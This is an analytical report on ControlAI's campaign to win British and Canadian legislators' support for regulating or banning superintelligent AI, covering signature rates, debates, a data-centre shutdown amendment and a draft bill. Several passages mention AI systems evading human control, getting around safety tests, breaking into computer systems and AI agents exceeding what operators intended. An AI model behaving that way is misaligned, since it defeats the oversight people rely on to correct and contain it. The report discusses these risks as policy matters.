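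García Martínez found that a legislator's party made little difference to how a meeting felt. But signing varied greatly by party, though we can't tell from the list whether Conservative MPs declined to meet or met and declined to sign. The imbalance matters politically because a third of the MPs who signed come from small parties with no prospect of leading a government. About 6 per cent of Labour MPs signed, which looks low partly because serving ministers have to defend government policy and could hardly sign.

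The signatories' experience partly makes up for their small number. Besides Browne, Camrose and the former environment minister Goldsmith, they include the former culture secretary John Whittingdale, the former Northern Ireland first minister Arlene Foster, and Lord Butler, who once ran the civil service. Two bishops have also signed. These names help ease the worry about looking foolish, since a new MP can point out that a former defence secretary has already signed. But former ministers no longer run departments, and many of them sit in the Lords, where they don't answer to voters and have little career left to risk.

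### How many names did the briefings produce?

ControlAI's most impressive figure is the share of legislators it met who signed the statement. That share was about one in three by May 2025, and a year later lgonza put it at 48.5 per cent.

lgonza's rate covers only people who had not supported the campaign before their meeting. It leaves out those who signed by email without meeting anyone, and those who signed in person before the meeting had started. These exclusions are sensible, because the campaigners should not take credit for persuading people who had already agreed. The rate also omits everyone who ignored the invitation or turned it down. And lgonza does not explain what happens to briefings attended only by staff, or to someone who signs six months after a meeting.

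ControlAI has not published the number of people behind the rate, but the number of briefings allows an estimate of how many of the 125 names it accounts for. García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings by February 2026, 126 to parliamentarians and 14 to staff alone. If all 126 parliamentarians were undecided beforehand and 48.5 per cent signed, her meetings produced about 61 names. lgonza mentions more than 160 meetings by May. If every one was a first briefing for someone undecided, the result is about 78 names, though this assumption is generous because García Martínez's own total includes follow-ups. The briefings therefore account for roughly 60 to 80 names, or about half to three fifths of the list.

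This estimate would fall if some of the people briefed had already signed, and rise if García Martínez's colleagues held many more meetings without her. The second possibility seems unlikely, since ControlAI reports on its page about its British work that it briefed just over 150 parliamentarians in total. The group would have needed to brief about 258 undecided legislators to account for all 125 names at a rate of 48.5 per cent.

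Between 47 and 64 people probably signed without being persuaded in a briefing. Emails from constituents account for five to ten of them. The others may have answered an email from ControlAI's staff or heard about the campaign from a colleague. The gap between briefings and signatures is clearest in the devolved legislatures. Of García Martínez's introductory briefings, 31 (about 22 per cent) were with devolved members or their staff. At the average rate, those briefings would have produced about 15 signatures, but 32 devolved members signed.

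*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* obscures this by saying that the 125 signatories "came from" the 160 or more meetings. Dividing one number by the other gives a conversion rate of 78 per cent, far above the rate lgonza reports a few lines later.

The unexplained names help ControlAI if, as Miotti argues, each new supporter makes the next one slightly easier to win. But someone who signs after reading an email has not spent 45 minutes on loss of control, and may have just read three paragraphs about Nobel Prize winners, security and a broken promise and found nothing to object to.

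The rise in the rate is also larger than it looks. If both figures are running totals, the first 70 or so legislators contributed about 23 signatures by May 2025. Between 60 and 68 per cent of the legislators at later meetings must then have signed to bring the total to between 61 and 78. The campaigners may have become that much more persuasive, but some of the early group probably signed after May 2025, which would inflate the later rate.

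Even if measured perfectly, the conversion rate would describe only lawmakers who agreed to a meeting. Andrea Miotti reports that the British campaign began with unsolicited messages to all lawmakers, and it has briefed about 9 per cent of them. Those who gave 45 minutes to an unknown non-profit were probably more curious or worried about AI than those who ignored the email. The rate therefore can't show how receptive the remaining 1,600 or so would be. By briefing them all, ControlAI could expect nearly 800 more signatures if they were just as receptive, but fewer than 80 if they were a tenth as receptive.

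One reason to think the problem is not severe is that the signing rate rose as García Martínez moved on from members known to be interested in AI. If interest in AI were the main reason people signed, the rate should have fallen. But she was also getting more introductions by then, and supporters who recommend a briefing to colleagues will tend to choose the ones most likely to agree, so the later meetings had a selection effect too.

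ControlAI could answer much of this by publishing an anonymous table showing the date of each invitation, whether the legislator accepted, and when they signed, if they did. It could also pick 50 MPs at random from those who have never replied and try much harder to reach them, perhaps through party colleagues. The share of those 50 who signed would be a far better guide to the rest of Parliament than the 48.5 per cent figure.

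### ControlAI against eight other campaigns

lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns to estimate how many signatures a campaign like this should expect. They looked at how many supporters each campaign recruited, how long it took, how many staff it had, and what advantages it started with, such as founders who were already political insiders. They concluded that ControlAI was among the fastest and most efficient in the group, and that donors should give it more money.

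Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded and which works with ControlAI. They took their data on ControlAI from its website, its impact report and its staff, who could comment on a draft. They disclose all this and invite criticism, but these ties and sources are reasons to check their calculations, which turn out to matter.

The table gives their figures for ControlAI and the three campaigns most like it. Zero Hour asks parliamentarians to back its Climate and Nature Bill. The Big Ask was Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate law, and the People's Pledge called for a referendum on membership of the European Union. The yearly rates for MPs alone are calculated from the same data, assuming that half of ControlAI's 93 Westminster supporters are MPs.

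| Campaign | Supporters | Period | All supporters per year | MPs per year | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI (from 2024) | 125, including about 46 MPs | 16 months | 94 | 35 | about 3 |
| Zero Hour (from 2020) | 246, including 192 MPs | about 5.5 years | 45 | 35 | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge (2011) | 87 MPs | about 12 months | 87 | 87 | 3–5 |
| The Big Ask (from 2005) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 | 118 | 10–20 |

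lgonza reports that Zero Hour recruited at about half ControlAI's speed. This is correct only if peers and devolved members count for as much as MPs. Among MPs alone the two campaigns are level, and ControlAI falls behind if its clock starts in September 2024. The People's Pledge was more than twice as fast. The Big Ask was faster still, and its 3.5 years run all the way to the passing of the Climate Change Act, so it may have collected its signatures more quickly than the table suggests. Peers are not worthless to a campaign, but the House of Commons is where a government can lose its majority.

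The claim about efficiency is also shaky. lgonza credits ControlAI with about 31 supporters a year for each member of staff who works on Parliament, and says this beats Zero Hour. But Zero Hour had between one and two such staff, so its figure could be anywhere from 22 to 45, and we can't tell which campaign did better. ControlAI clearly beats the Big Ask on this measure, because the Big Ask needed 10 to 20 people for its parliamentary work.

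Some of the other campaigns are of little use for judging how fast an unknown non-profit ought to recruit MPs. Greenpeace's 223,737 pledges came from voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign's 1,152 signatures came from local councillors. Results UK, an international development charity, counts members of the informal cross-party groups it helps to run. The Net Zero Scrutiny Group consisted of Conservative MPs who wrote letters to *The Telegraph*, so no outsiders were trying to win them over.

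lgonza rates the difficulty of each request too, and treats ControlAI's as high because it concerns a controversial and technical subject. That seems too generous for a statement that asks ministers to keep a promise. Zero Hour's supporters back a particular bill, with clauses that a minister can attack, and yet it gets the same rating. lgonza also plays down the Big Ask's 412 signatures on the grounds that MPs were essentially adding their names to a list. This is true, but it is equally true of ControlAI's supporters. The MPs in the Big Ask signed an early day motion, a formal proposal that Parliament publishes but almost never debates, whereas ControlAI's statement has no parliamentary status at all.

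ControlAI has a much stronger case on novelty. By 2005 most politicians accepted that climate change was real, and a YouGov poll showed 61 per cent support for an EU referendum before the People's Pledge began. Boris Johnson signed the Pledge within ten days. ControlAI had nobody comparable. lgonza could find only one sitting legislator in the world, the US congressman Ted Lieu, who had signed a statement about extinction from AI before ControlAI started. The search was not exhaustive, but nobody seems to have produced a counterexample. Three staff did well to bring in about 35 MPs a year from that starting point, when AI companies had far better access to ministers.

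The campaign had somewhat more advantages than lgonza suggests. The start of its text came from the 2023 statement, which the people who run the AI companies had already signed. A campaign on a new subject rarely begins with its opponents' leaders on record as agreeing with it. The end of the text came from the governing party's promise of binding rules.

The comparison leaves out how firmly signatories hold their position. In October 2011, 81 Conservative MPs defied their party's orders and voted for an EU referendum. ControlAI's supporters had not faced a vote like that when lgonza wrote. Elections can also cut support quickly. The Conservative Environment Network, another of the eight, had more than 130 MPs at its peak and 49 after the 2024 election. ControlAI is better protected because its supporters come from several parties, but more than half of its MPs are Labour, so it would lose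 a large part of its support in the Commons if Labour had a bad election.

lgonza and the co-author chose well-known campaigns that had mostly succeeded. This makes the test harder for ControlAI, and keeping up with such company on some measures is to its credit. But the choice makes the comparison useless for judging what is likely to happen next. The Big Ask led to an act of Parliament and the People's Pledge helped to bring about a referendum, so a reader could easily conclude that a hundred or so signatures usually lead somewhere. To work out the real odds, someone would have to include the campaigns that collected a hundred signatures and then achieved nothing.

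## What did the British Parliament and government do next?

By 9 December 2025, more than 100 legislators had signed ControlAI's statement. Over the following year, supporters at Westminster pushed for further action through debates, an amendment and a bill, but these produced no new law. Ministers became more willing to talk about losing control of AI, but they rejected a ban on superintelligence and have still not introduced the binding rules that Labour promised in 2024.

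### Three debates and a question

On 10 December MPs debated AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where they cannot vote on the topic. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened with what he called "the good, the bad and the potential end of the world". For the last part he quoted Hinton, Bengio and the 2023 statement on extinction, and he urged the government to bring in an AI bill. He thanked two people from PauseAI for helping him prepare, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes the parliamentary record. He did not mention ControlAI, although another MP noticed its staff in the public gallery.

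Twelve backbenchers had three minutes each, and most of them used the time for more immediate concerns than human extinction. Jim Shannon described scammers who clone a relative's voice and ask for emergency money. Chris Evans defended novelists whose books AI companies copy without paying. Mark Sewards said he had shut down "AI Mark", a chatbot replica of himself, because it made more work than it saved. Only Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru called for a global prohibition on superintelligence, to last until people can understand and control it. All of his party's MPs had signed ControlAI's statement by the following May. Ben Spencer, speaking for the Conservatives, said it was "naive at best and dangerous at worst" to expect hostile states to observe international protocols on AI.

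With a few minutes to cover a dozen other topics, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied on chatbots, investment and sign language but did not mention superintelligence. A week earlier, in a written answer headed *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2025) had told an MP that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" and that the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, was studying loss of control.

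The House of Lords gave the subject more attention. On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened a short debate by thanking ControlAI for its support "in preparing this speech" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, to prevent its development in Britain, and to champion an international ban. Baroness Ritchie, a Labour peer, said she understood from "helpful briefings by ControlAI policy advisers" that no technical solution was in sight. Lord Goldsmith backed a prohibition and asked whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms, as nuclear power plants do.

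Fairfax also overstated one of the campaign's weaker claims. He told peers that the head of Anthropic put the chance of AI "destroying humanity" at 10 to 25 per cent, but the campaigners' own notes give that range for a "civilizational catastrophe".

Other peers raised different issues. Baroness Kidron talked about Britain's dependence on American technology firms, citing a £240 million defence contract with Palantir. Baroness Bennett doubted that today's approach would ever produce human-level AI, and was more concerned about what happens to AI services when the power fails. Baroness Harding suggested a commission like the one the philosopher Mary Warnock led in the 1980s, which settled how long scientists could experiment on human embryos when no one could yet keep an embryo alive that long. For the government, Lord Leong said that a recent warning from the head of MI5 about AI systems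 evading human control was not about "panic or science fiction scenarios". He pointed to £15 million for research on keeping AI controllable, and said he personally thought it would be very difficult to cover everything in one AI bill.

Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a former Labour minister, raised the subject twice more that month. On 26 January he asked what plans the government had to regulate the development of superintelligent AI. According to Hansard, the minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that people still disagree about how to define superintelligence and "whether it is achievable". The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones asked how ministers could claim to take the issue seriously when, 18 months after promising binding regulation, they had not even published a consultation. Lloyd said she would keep peers updated. Des Browne, who argued in print that superintelligence could cause human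 extinction, asked only whether existing regulators were up to the job.

Three days later Hunt opened a debate on an international moratorium and again thanked ControlAI. In the transcript on Parallel Parliament, five of the ten peers who spoke before the minister broadly supported a moratorium or prohibition. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium "highly desirable" but impossible in the short term while Donald Trump was president. The other four opposed a moratorium or wanted something else. Lord Tarassenko had talked to people at the AI Security Institute and concluded that a moratorium would be unenforceable. He was more interested in whether the institute should have a legal right to test companies' models, which it can test only if the companies agree.

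Lord Markham, for the Conservatives, argued that superintelligence would be much easier to build in secret than a nuclear weapon, so Britain would be restricting itself while North Korea or al-Qaeda carried on. This is a good objection to Britain stopping alone, but Hunt had asked for an international agreement. Markham's premise is also doubtful because, as Goldsmith had pointed out three weeks earlier, the most advanced AI needs scarce chips, which are made with even scarcer machines and used in enormous data centres. Lloyd never used the word "moratorium" in her reply. She said Britain would be safest as a global leader in developing and deploying AI.

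The table counts how many speakers used the word "extinction" at each sitting, leaving out ministers and people who only intervened briefly.

| Sitting | Opened by | Campaign group the opener thanked | Used the word "extinction" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December, Westminster Hall | Iqbal Mohamed | PauseAI | 1 of 15 |
| 8 January, Lords debate | Lord Fairfax | ControlAI | 3 of 12 |
| 26 January, Lords question | Lord Hunt | None | 0 of 6 |
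| 29 January, Lords debate | Lord Hunt | ControlAI | 2 of 10 |

The count slightly understates the concern, because Hunt warned of weapons that could destroy "all life on earth" without using the word. Still, most speakers did not say that AI might wipe out humanity, and no minister did, even in debates that campaigners had helped to prepare.

The openers' thanks show that ControlAI helped with both Lords debates, but the debates might have happened without it. Fairfax told peers that he had first spoken about the danger in his twenties, after reading a book called *The Silicon Idol*. The wording of some speeches is better evidence of what the briefings achieved. Baroness Foster, who also thanked ControlAI on 29 January, had explained on 8 January that AI systems are not built piece by piece but "grown", which is García Martínez's key phrase. Goldsmith quoted the head of Anthropic as guessing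 that people understand "maybe" 3 per cent of how AI systems work. By the end of the month, Clement-Jones was giving the figure without the "maybe".

On 3 February Luciana Berger, who publicly leads ControlAI's British campaign, asked when the government expected superintelligence to arrive. Leong's answer, also recorded on Parallel Parliament, was that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, and that this would significantly affect the economy and national security. This was clearer than Lloyd's answer eight days before.

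### A switch for the data centres

In March 2026 Alex Sobel tried to get superintelligence covered in law by amending a government bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. His amendment, New Clause 12 (NC12), would have added an emergency power to the bill. Choosing a government bill was shrewd because it was sure of parliamentary time.

ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes a power that would let a minister, as a last resort, order data centres in Britain to shut down during an AI security or operational emergency. Suppose an AI agent running on servers in Slough were attacking hospital networks and its owner could not stop it. The minister could order the operator to turn the servers off, but the order would not affect a copy of the agent running in Virginia.

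The amendment would define superintelligence as AI that can damage national security, escape human control and "upend international stability" without anyone directing it. ControlAI, which worked on the text with Sobel, hoped this would be the first legal definition of superintelligence anywhere. The definition covers what a system could do to a country and leaves out how intelligent the system is. Sobel told *The Telegraph* that superintelligent AI beyond human control "could rival a nuclear strike in the harm it inflicts", which would be severe but well short of extinction.

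More than ten MPs from several parties supported the amendment, compared with about 40 who had signed the campaign statement by then. An amendment does not need a long list of supporters, so the difference is weak evidence of how the other MPs would have voted. In a July article for the parliamentary magazine *The House*, *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel encouraged the Lords to take the proposal forward in the autumn, which implies that the Commons had not accepted it. He also admitted that a kill switch has limits, and announced that he would introduce a bill to deal with the deeper problem.

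### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

Sobel introduced that bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher about ten minutes, at a busy time of the parliamentary day, to argue for a new law. The speech is the main benefit for a campaign. One opponent may speak for as long, and MPs then decide whether to let the member bring in the bill. They often agree without a vote, because agreeing doesn't commit anyone to supporting the bill later.

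In the passages that Pinsent Masons quotes, Sobel talks about sovereignty. He describes superintelligence as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and tells MPs that "we need to take back control", using the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union. His July article had cited warnings of "an extinction risk", but its main argument was about national security.

The details come from ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft published before Sobel introduced the bill, so some clauses may have changed. The definition of superintelligence is almost unchanged. It covers any AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

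This definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its owner intends. An AI that obeyed its makers perfectly would still be illegal if it could overpower the army, so the ban would cover misuse as well as loss of control. The word "extinction" does not appear in the draft, and a minister could accept every clause on ordinary national security grounds.

It is hard to prove that a system could overpower the state before it has tried. The draft therefore also restricts the steps that lead towards such a system, which it calls precursors:

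- **Computing power.** The home secretary would designate the main suppliers of AI computing in Britain. They would have to record who their customers are, how much computing each one gets and, as far as they know, what it is for.
- **Dangerous skills.** Developers would have to take precautions against improving a model's ability to hack, to manipulate people into harmful acts, to acquire money, or to develop weapons and other high-risk technology. They might, for example, have to filter the training data.
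- **Automated AI research.** The draft forbids anyone to let AI systems do a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy", meaning that no human has approved the aims and methods before each important stage.

The last of these would affect companies immediately. If a laboratory in London let AI agents choose and run the experiments for its next model while its staff only read the results, the people responsible could face life in prison. They could not defend themselves by showing that they meant the work to be beneficial or had followed a voluntary safety code.

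The second precursor could cause more trouble for ordinary software companies. A model that gets better at finding faults in code will usually also get better at breaking into computers. Under the draft, if a company's work materially improved a model's hacking, a court would presume that the company had run a substantial risk of developing superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to show that the company ignored the risk or went ahead unreasonably, and the draft says that precautions must be proportionate. Even so, a cautious company might prefer to train its coding models elsewhere.

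Companies that broke the ban could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court would normally order the models destroyed. Inspectors could enter business premises and test a system without letting the company watch. If a model's dangerous skills were approaching a level that threatened national security, the home secretary could order a company to stop an activity for up to six months at a time, even if the company had broken no law.

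The draft would not make it an offence to build superintelligence entirely abroad, where most of the leading companies do their work. It would therefore oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban, although Parliament cannot make the United States or China sign a treaty. The government would also have to hold an international meeting of ministers every six months and keep plans for running the country if someone builds a superintelligence anyway.

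All this goes far beyond the campaign statement. Sobel's bill would make some kinds of AI research a crime on the same level as murder.

MPs were due to debate the bill at its second reading on Friday 13 November, but they almost certainly did not. Bills like Sobel's come after those of MPs who have won a place in a yearly ballot, and when time runs out a single member can block one by calling "object". No report of a debate or a vote that day seems to exist. Six days later Ben Lake led what he called the first ever debate on regulating advanced AI in the Commons chamber (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*). That description would be wrong if MPs had just debated Sobel's bill there.

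Lake's debate either took some time to arrange or was his second attempt. *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026) had announced one for the evening of 26 October, but that debate either was postponed or took place outside the main chamber. Lake's demands were much the same on both occasions: binding rules for the most powerful systems, restrictions on developing superintelligence, and an international agreement.

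### Seventy names for a ban

On 11 September, three days after Sobel introduced the bill, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support it. *The Guardian* first reported the letter, and ControlAI published it. Stan reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers, Labour's John McDonnell and the broadcaster Floella Benjamin. The signatories also wanted Burnham to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to assemble "a coalition of the willing" against what they called a national and international security threat.

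The letter calling for a ban came from MPs and peers, so the fair comparison is with the 93 signatories that the earlier, milder statement had at Westminster in May. If everyone who signed the letter had also signed the statement, about three quarters of those 93 went on to support the ban. The statement had 125 signatories in total, more than 50 above the letter's count, but 32 of them sat in the devolved legislatures.

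The true share may be lower, because some of the 70 could be new. The remaining 20 or so do not necessarily oppose a ban. Some may have missed the email, and any who joined Burnham's government over the summer could not publicly back a bill it opposed. ControlAI could clear this up by saying whom it asked and who refused.

Signing the letter was a much firmer commitment than signing the campaign statement. A legislator could sign the statement while wanting nothing more than safety tests, but the 70 who signed the letter, about one in 20 members of the two Houses, asked for a particular bill that includes prison sentences. The letter is weaker evidence of their views on extinction, because both it and the bill are about security. The 70 also include peers as well as MPs, and only the MPs could vote the bill through the Commons.

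The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Narayan gave fuller reasons at Labour's autumn conference, arguing that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. According to Breese, he said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a leading language model there. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

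Neither reason is convincing. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains a model on copyrighted work without permission risks a lawsuit from the owners, but that is not a ban on training, and a developer who pays for its data avoids that risk. The courts have barely tested the point. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over a model trained on its photographs, it had to drop that part of the case because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. The government is also trying to end the shortage of data centres. In January, Leong had boasted to the Lords of new zones that would provide gigawatts of computing capacity by 2030.

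### What the government's policy is now

The government has never formally withdrawn Labour's manifesto promise of binding regulation, but for two years its ministers have said that existing regulators should deal with most AI where people use it. Under this approach, the medicines regulator handles AI in healthcare and the financial regulator handles it in banks. As recently as 16 July 2026, the government told the Lords "we will legislate where we need to", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. Relying on existing regulators works tolerably well for a hospital's diagnostic software, but it offers no obvious way to stop a company from building a dangerous system before anyone uses it, as Clement-Jones complained in January.

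Burnham's arrival in July changed how the government was organised more than it changed policy. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reports that he abolished the science and technology department, which had been in charge of AI. Narayan now attends Cabinet. On 7 September, the day before Sobel introduced his bill, Narayan told MPs in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) about incidents over the summer in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. He wrote that Britain's ability to "understand, secure, and control" such systems had to advance along with them. This was much closer to the campaigners' subject than anything he had said in Westminster Hall nine months earlier.

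People with other concerns were also pressing for a law. In mid-September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a new system of legal oversight, according to The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026). On 23 September Narayan wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business and science committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". A few days later he told the Labour conference that a bill was unnecessary.

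The prime minister has put more weight on diplomacy. Burnham told the same conference that he would use the G20 presidency to put AI "centre stage" and develop a global code for it. On 30 November he went further in front of a committee of MPs. In the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he calls that day "the start of a new conversation about AI". He read out a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that companies are now using AI to build their next models, and that nobody knows whether AI could eventually do this without human involvement.

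Sobel's bill would make the most autonomous forms of that work a crime. Burnham responded to the warning with a set of principles on AI safety. The companies still deal with the institute under voluntary agreements.

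## Did the same approach work in Canada and Germany?

In Britain, ControlAI first collected signatures for a mild request and only later for a ban. In Canada, it asked for an international ban from the start, and by late November 2026 more than 40 of the 448 MPs and senators had publicly agreed. That is a slightly larger share than in Britain, but about half of the Canadian signatories are from one party that signed as a group. The German campaign had one public supporter in April 2026, and too little is known about it to say whether it has worked.

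### One man in Ottawa

Samuel Buteau, who posts on LessWrong as Ishual, runs the Canadian campaign. He came from Mila, the Quebec AI institute, where he worked on safety with Yoshua Bengio. Buteau can say that he and Bengio were colleagues, while García Martínez has to explain to British MPs who Bengio is.

Buteau held his first meeting in July 2025. By November 2026 he had briefed more than 100 MPs and more than 20 senators, each for at least half an hour. He counts over 200 briefings in all, so roughly a third were probably return visits. Most of the first meetings took place by about April 2026. ControlAI reports briefing more than 120 Canadian legislators in the first nine months or so, and Buteau seems to have added only about 15 since then.

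These figures come from the campaign, but Lobbied's page *Samuel Buteau*, which lists his lobbying contacts, allows a partial check. ControlAI says Buteau briefed 34 legislators in February 2026. The page names 27 people he contacted between 6 and 27 February and lists other contacts that month without names, so the claim looks about right. The page doesn't show how long they talked or whether extinction came up.

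### What Canadian legislators signed

The Canadian statement defines superintelligent AI as Alex Sobel's amendment in Britain does, by the damage a system could do to a country without anyone directing it. It says that many AI systems are benign but superintelligent AI is not, and cites warnings from Nobel Prize winners, scientists and company heads of "an extinction risk on par with nuclear war". It ends by calling for Canada to negotiate a ban on superintelligent AI with other countries, on the principle of "trust but verify". Ronald Reagan used that phrase about arms control with the Soviet Union, so it suggests inspections.

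Canadian signatories commit to more than British ones. They themselves state that superintelligent AI is dangerous and that countries should ban it, while British signatories ask only for binding regulation. The Canadian text also overstates its evidence, because the 2023 statement called for AI to be as high a priority as nuclear war but did not say that the two risks were equally large.

The Canadian request is easier to accept in one respect, though, because it asks the government to negotiate. An MP can sign without backing any domestic law, and Canadian companies lose nothing unless other countries agree to the ban.

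ControlAI published the statement in June 2026, a few days before the government released its national AI strategy. More than 30 legislators supported it at launch, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*. ControlAI's own list that month had only 13 entries, because Martin Champoux signed on behalf of every MP in the Bloc Québécois, the party that wants independence for Quebec. The Bloc won 22 seats in 2025, but one of those MPs, Simon-Pierre Savard-Tremblay, now sits as an independent and signed separately. The 12 individual signatories and about 21 Bloc MPs bring the total to about 33. The individuals included two former Liberal cabinet ministers, Jonathan Wilkinson and Steven Guilbeault, and four Conservative MPs, including William Stevenson.

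### How many of the people he briefed signed?

The number of supporters, 40, is equal to about 30 per cent of the 135 legislators briefed, compared with lgonza's 48.5 per cent for Britain. The 30 per cent figure overstates persuasion because Champoux signed for the whole Bloc, whether or not each member had met Buteau. Outside the Bloc, about 20 people signed individually, which is 15 to 18 per cent of the non-Bloc legislators briefed, depending on how many of the 135 were Bloc members.

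The lobbying records suggest a similar rate. Lobbied lists 27 people for February, including two Bloc MPs. Four of the other 25, or 16 per cent, were on ControlAI's list in June.

The same records support Buteau's claim that he won these people over in person. Nine of the 12 individuals on the June list are named among his contacts between February and the end of May. He contacted Wilkinson and Guilbeault at least twice each. In Britain, by contrast, about half of the signatories probably never had a briefing.

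| | Britain | Canada | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main request | Binding regulation | International prohibition | International prohibition |
| Legislators briefed | Just over 150 | Over 135 | No separate figure |
| Share of all legislators briefed | About 9% | About 30% | Unknown |
| Public supporters | 125 (May 2026) | Over 40 (November 2026) | 1 (April 2026) |
| Supporters as a share of all legislators | About 7% | About 9% | Under 1% |

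The tougher request is an obvious reason for Canada's lower rate, but other differences may matter more. Buteau has met about three in ten members of the Canadian Parliament. If the most interested members accept invitations first, his meetings have included a much larger share of unconvinced members than his British colleagues' had. He has also had less time. By late November the statement had been public for only five months, Parliament was on its summer break for much of that time, and one person had to do all the follow-up.

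Party discipline probably matters too. AI Governance Tracker lists seven senators who signed, out of the 20-odd whom Buteau briefed, or perhaps a quarter to a third. Outside the Bloc, it lists eight MPs out of at least 80 briefed, or no more than one in ten. Senators and MPs got the same request, so its difficulty cannot explain the gap. Canadian senators keep their seats until they are 75, and most belong to groups that do not tell them how to vote. MPs depend on their parties, and the Bloc's joint signature suggests that at least one party treated signing as a party decision. The numbers are small, and the tracker's list is missing a few later signatories, but even if all of those were MPs, senators would still have signed at a higher rate.

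If that is right, a campaigner in Ottawa may gain more from an hour with a party's leadership than from 20 meetings with its backbenchers. The list has grown by only about ten names since June, even though a resignation at Anthropic in September put extinction on the front pages.

### What the committees heard and recommended

The ethics and privacy committee of Canada's House of Commons agreed on 17 September 2025 to study the challenges of AI and its regulation. It then heard from many of the people who worry most about extinction from AI. According to the House of Commons record, Connor Leahy of ControlAI asked for a negotiated prohibition on superintelligence, limits on precursors such as AI that improves itself, and for Canada to prevent anyone from building superintelligence there. The last request goes beyond the campaign statement. Gabriel Alfour told the same meeting that extinction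 was the most urgent risk.

The witnesses at another meeting were Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, the Montreal computer scientist David Krueger, and Canada's privacy commissioner, according to openparliament.ca. ControlAI's staff also testified to the House industry committee and to two Senate committees, one on human rights and the other on transport and communications. The Senate heard Leahy alongside Emily Laidlaw, a specialist in cybersecurity law who argued that Canada needed to update its laws for AI.

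ControlAI (2026) says that its work "led to" the hearings. This is doubtful for the ethics committee, because Buteau had held his first meeting only two months before the committee agreed to its study, and Parliament was not sitting for most of that time. ControlAI more plausibly influenced who testified. Senators could also hear the warning from Geoffrey Hinton, who is better known than any campaigner and appeared before the Senate of Canada's social affairs committee.

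There is little evidence so far that the testimony changed what committees recommend. The ethics committee does not seem to have published a final report. The human rights committee has published *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (Senate of Canada), and its summary begins with jobs, inequality and surveillance at work. In April 2026 the House heritage committee urged the government to require clear labels on AI-generated content (CFJC Today, *AI content should be labelled, heritage committee says*, 2026), which would help people identify fake photographs but does not address loss of control.

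When a witness warns legislators about extinction, the press may emphasize another risk. In April a witness told a Senate committee that Canada must ban superintelligence to guard against both the erosion of democracy and human extinction. The Wire Report covered the testimony under the headline *Feds must ban development of superintelligence to prevent democratic erosion* (2026), which did not mention extinction.

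MPs have since grown interested in a permanent House committee on AI, according to *MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament's agenda* (Legree, 2026). The idea has support across parties, partly because so many existing committees are studying AI at once. Such a committee would give campaigners a regular audience, although it would have many other subjects to cover.

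### How the minister answered

Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, had to respond to the extinction warning several times in September 2026. On 9 September he told reporters that such warnings were not new and that both regulatory and technical solutions existed. For regulation, he pointed to a privacy bill and a new regulator with "the power to hold these big companies to account" (The Canadian Press' *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher quits over safety fears* (2026)). A privacy regulator can act against a company that mishandles personal data, but it would be poorly suited to stopping that company from training a system nobody can control.

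A week later, someone at a conference in Montreal asked Solomon whether AI posed an existential risk. He avoided the question, replying, "We take all the risks seriously." The Canadian Press' *Why are we talking about an existential threat from AI?* (2026) reports that the national strategy had given Canada's AI Safety Institute $50 million, and that Solomon announced up to $300 million from Canada and Germany for LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, which is trying to develop a safer kind of AI. This funding addresses the campaigners' fear that nobody knows how to control superintelligence, but it doesn't stop companies from building it in the meantime.

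The Canadian government came closest to the campaign's request at the United Nations. On 22 September the prime minister, Mark Carney, signed a statement by 20 countries that described AI systems getting around safety tests and breaking into real computer systems. The statement proposed that states look into setting up a global body that would write standards, make it possible to check compliance, and call governments together "when capability thresholds are crossed". ControlAI's supporters also want compliance to be checked. But under the proposal governments would meet after a company had crossed a threshold, while a prohibition is meant to prevent anyone from crossing it.

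The next day Solomon said Canada was "absolutely advocating" for regulation alongside its partners. When a reporter asked whether Canada was leading the effort, he talked about domestic policy instead, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). Finland, Norway, Ireland and South Africa also signed the UN statement, and ControlAI lists none of them among the countries where it briefs legislators.

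### The group that was there first

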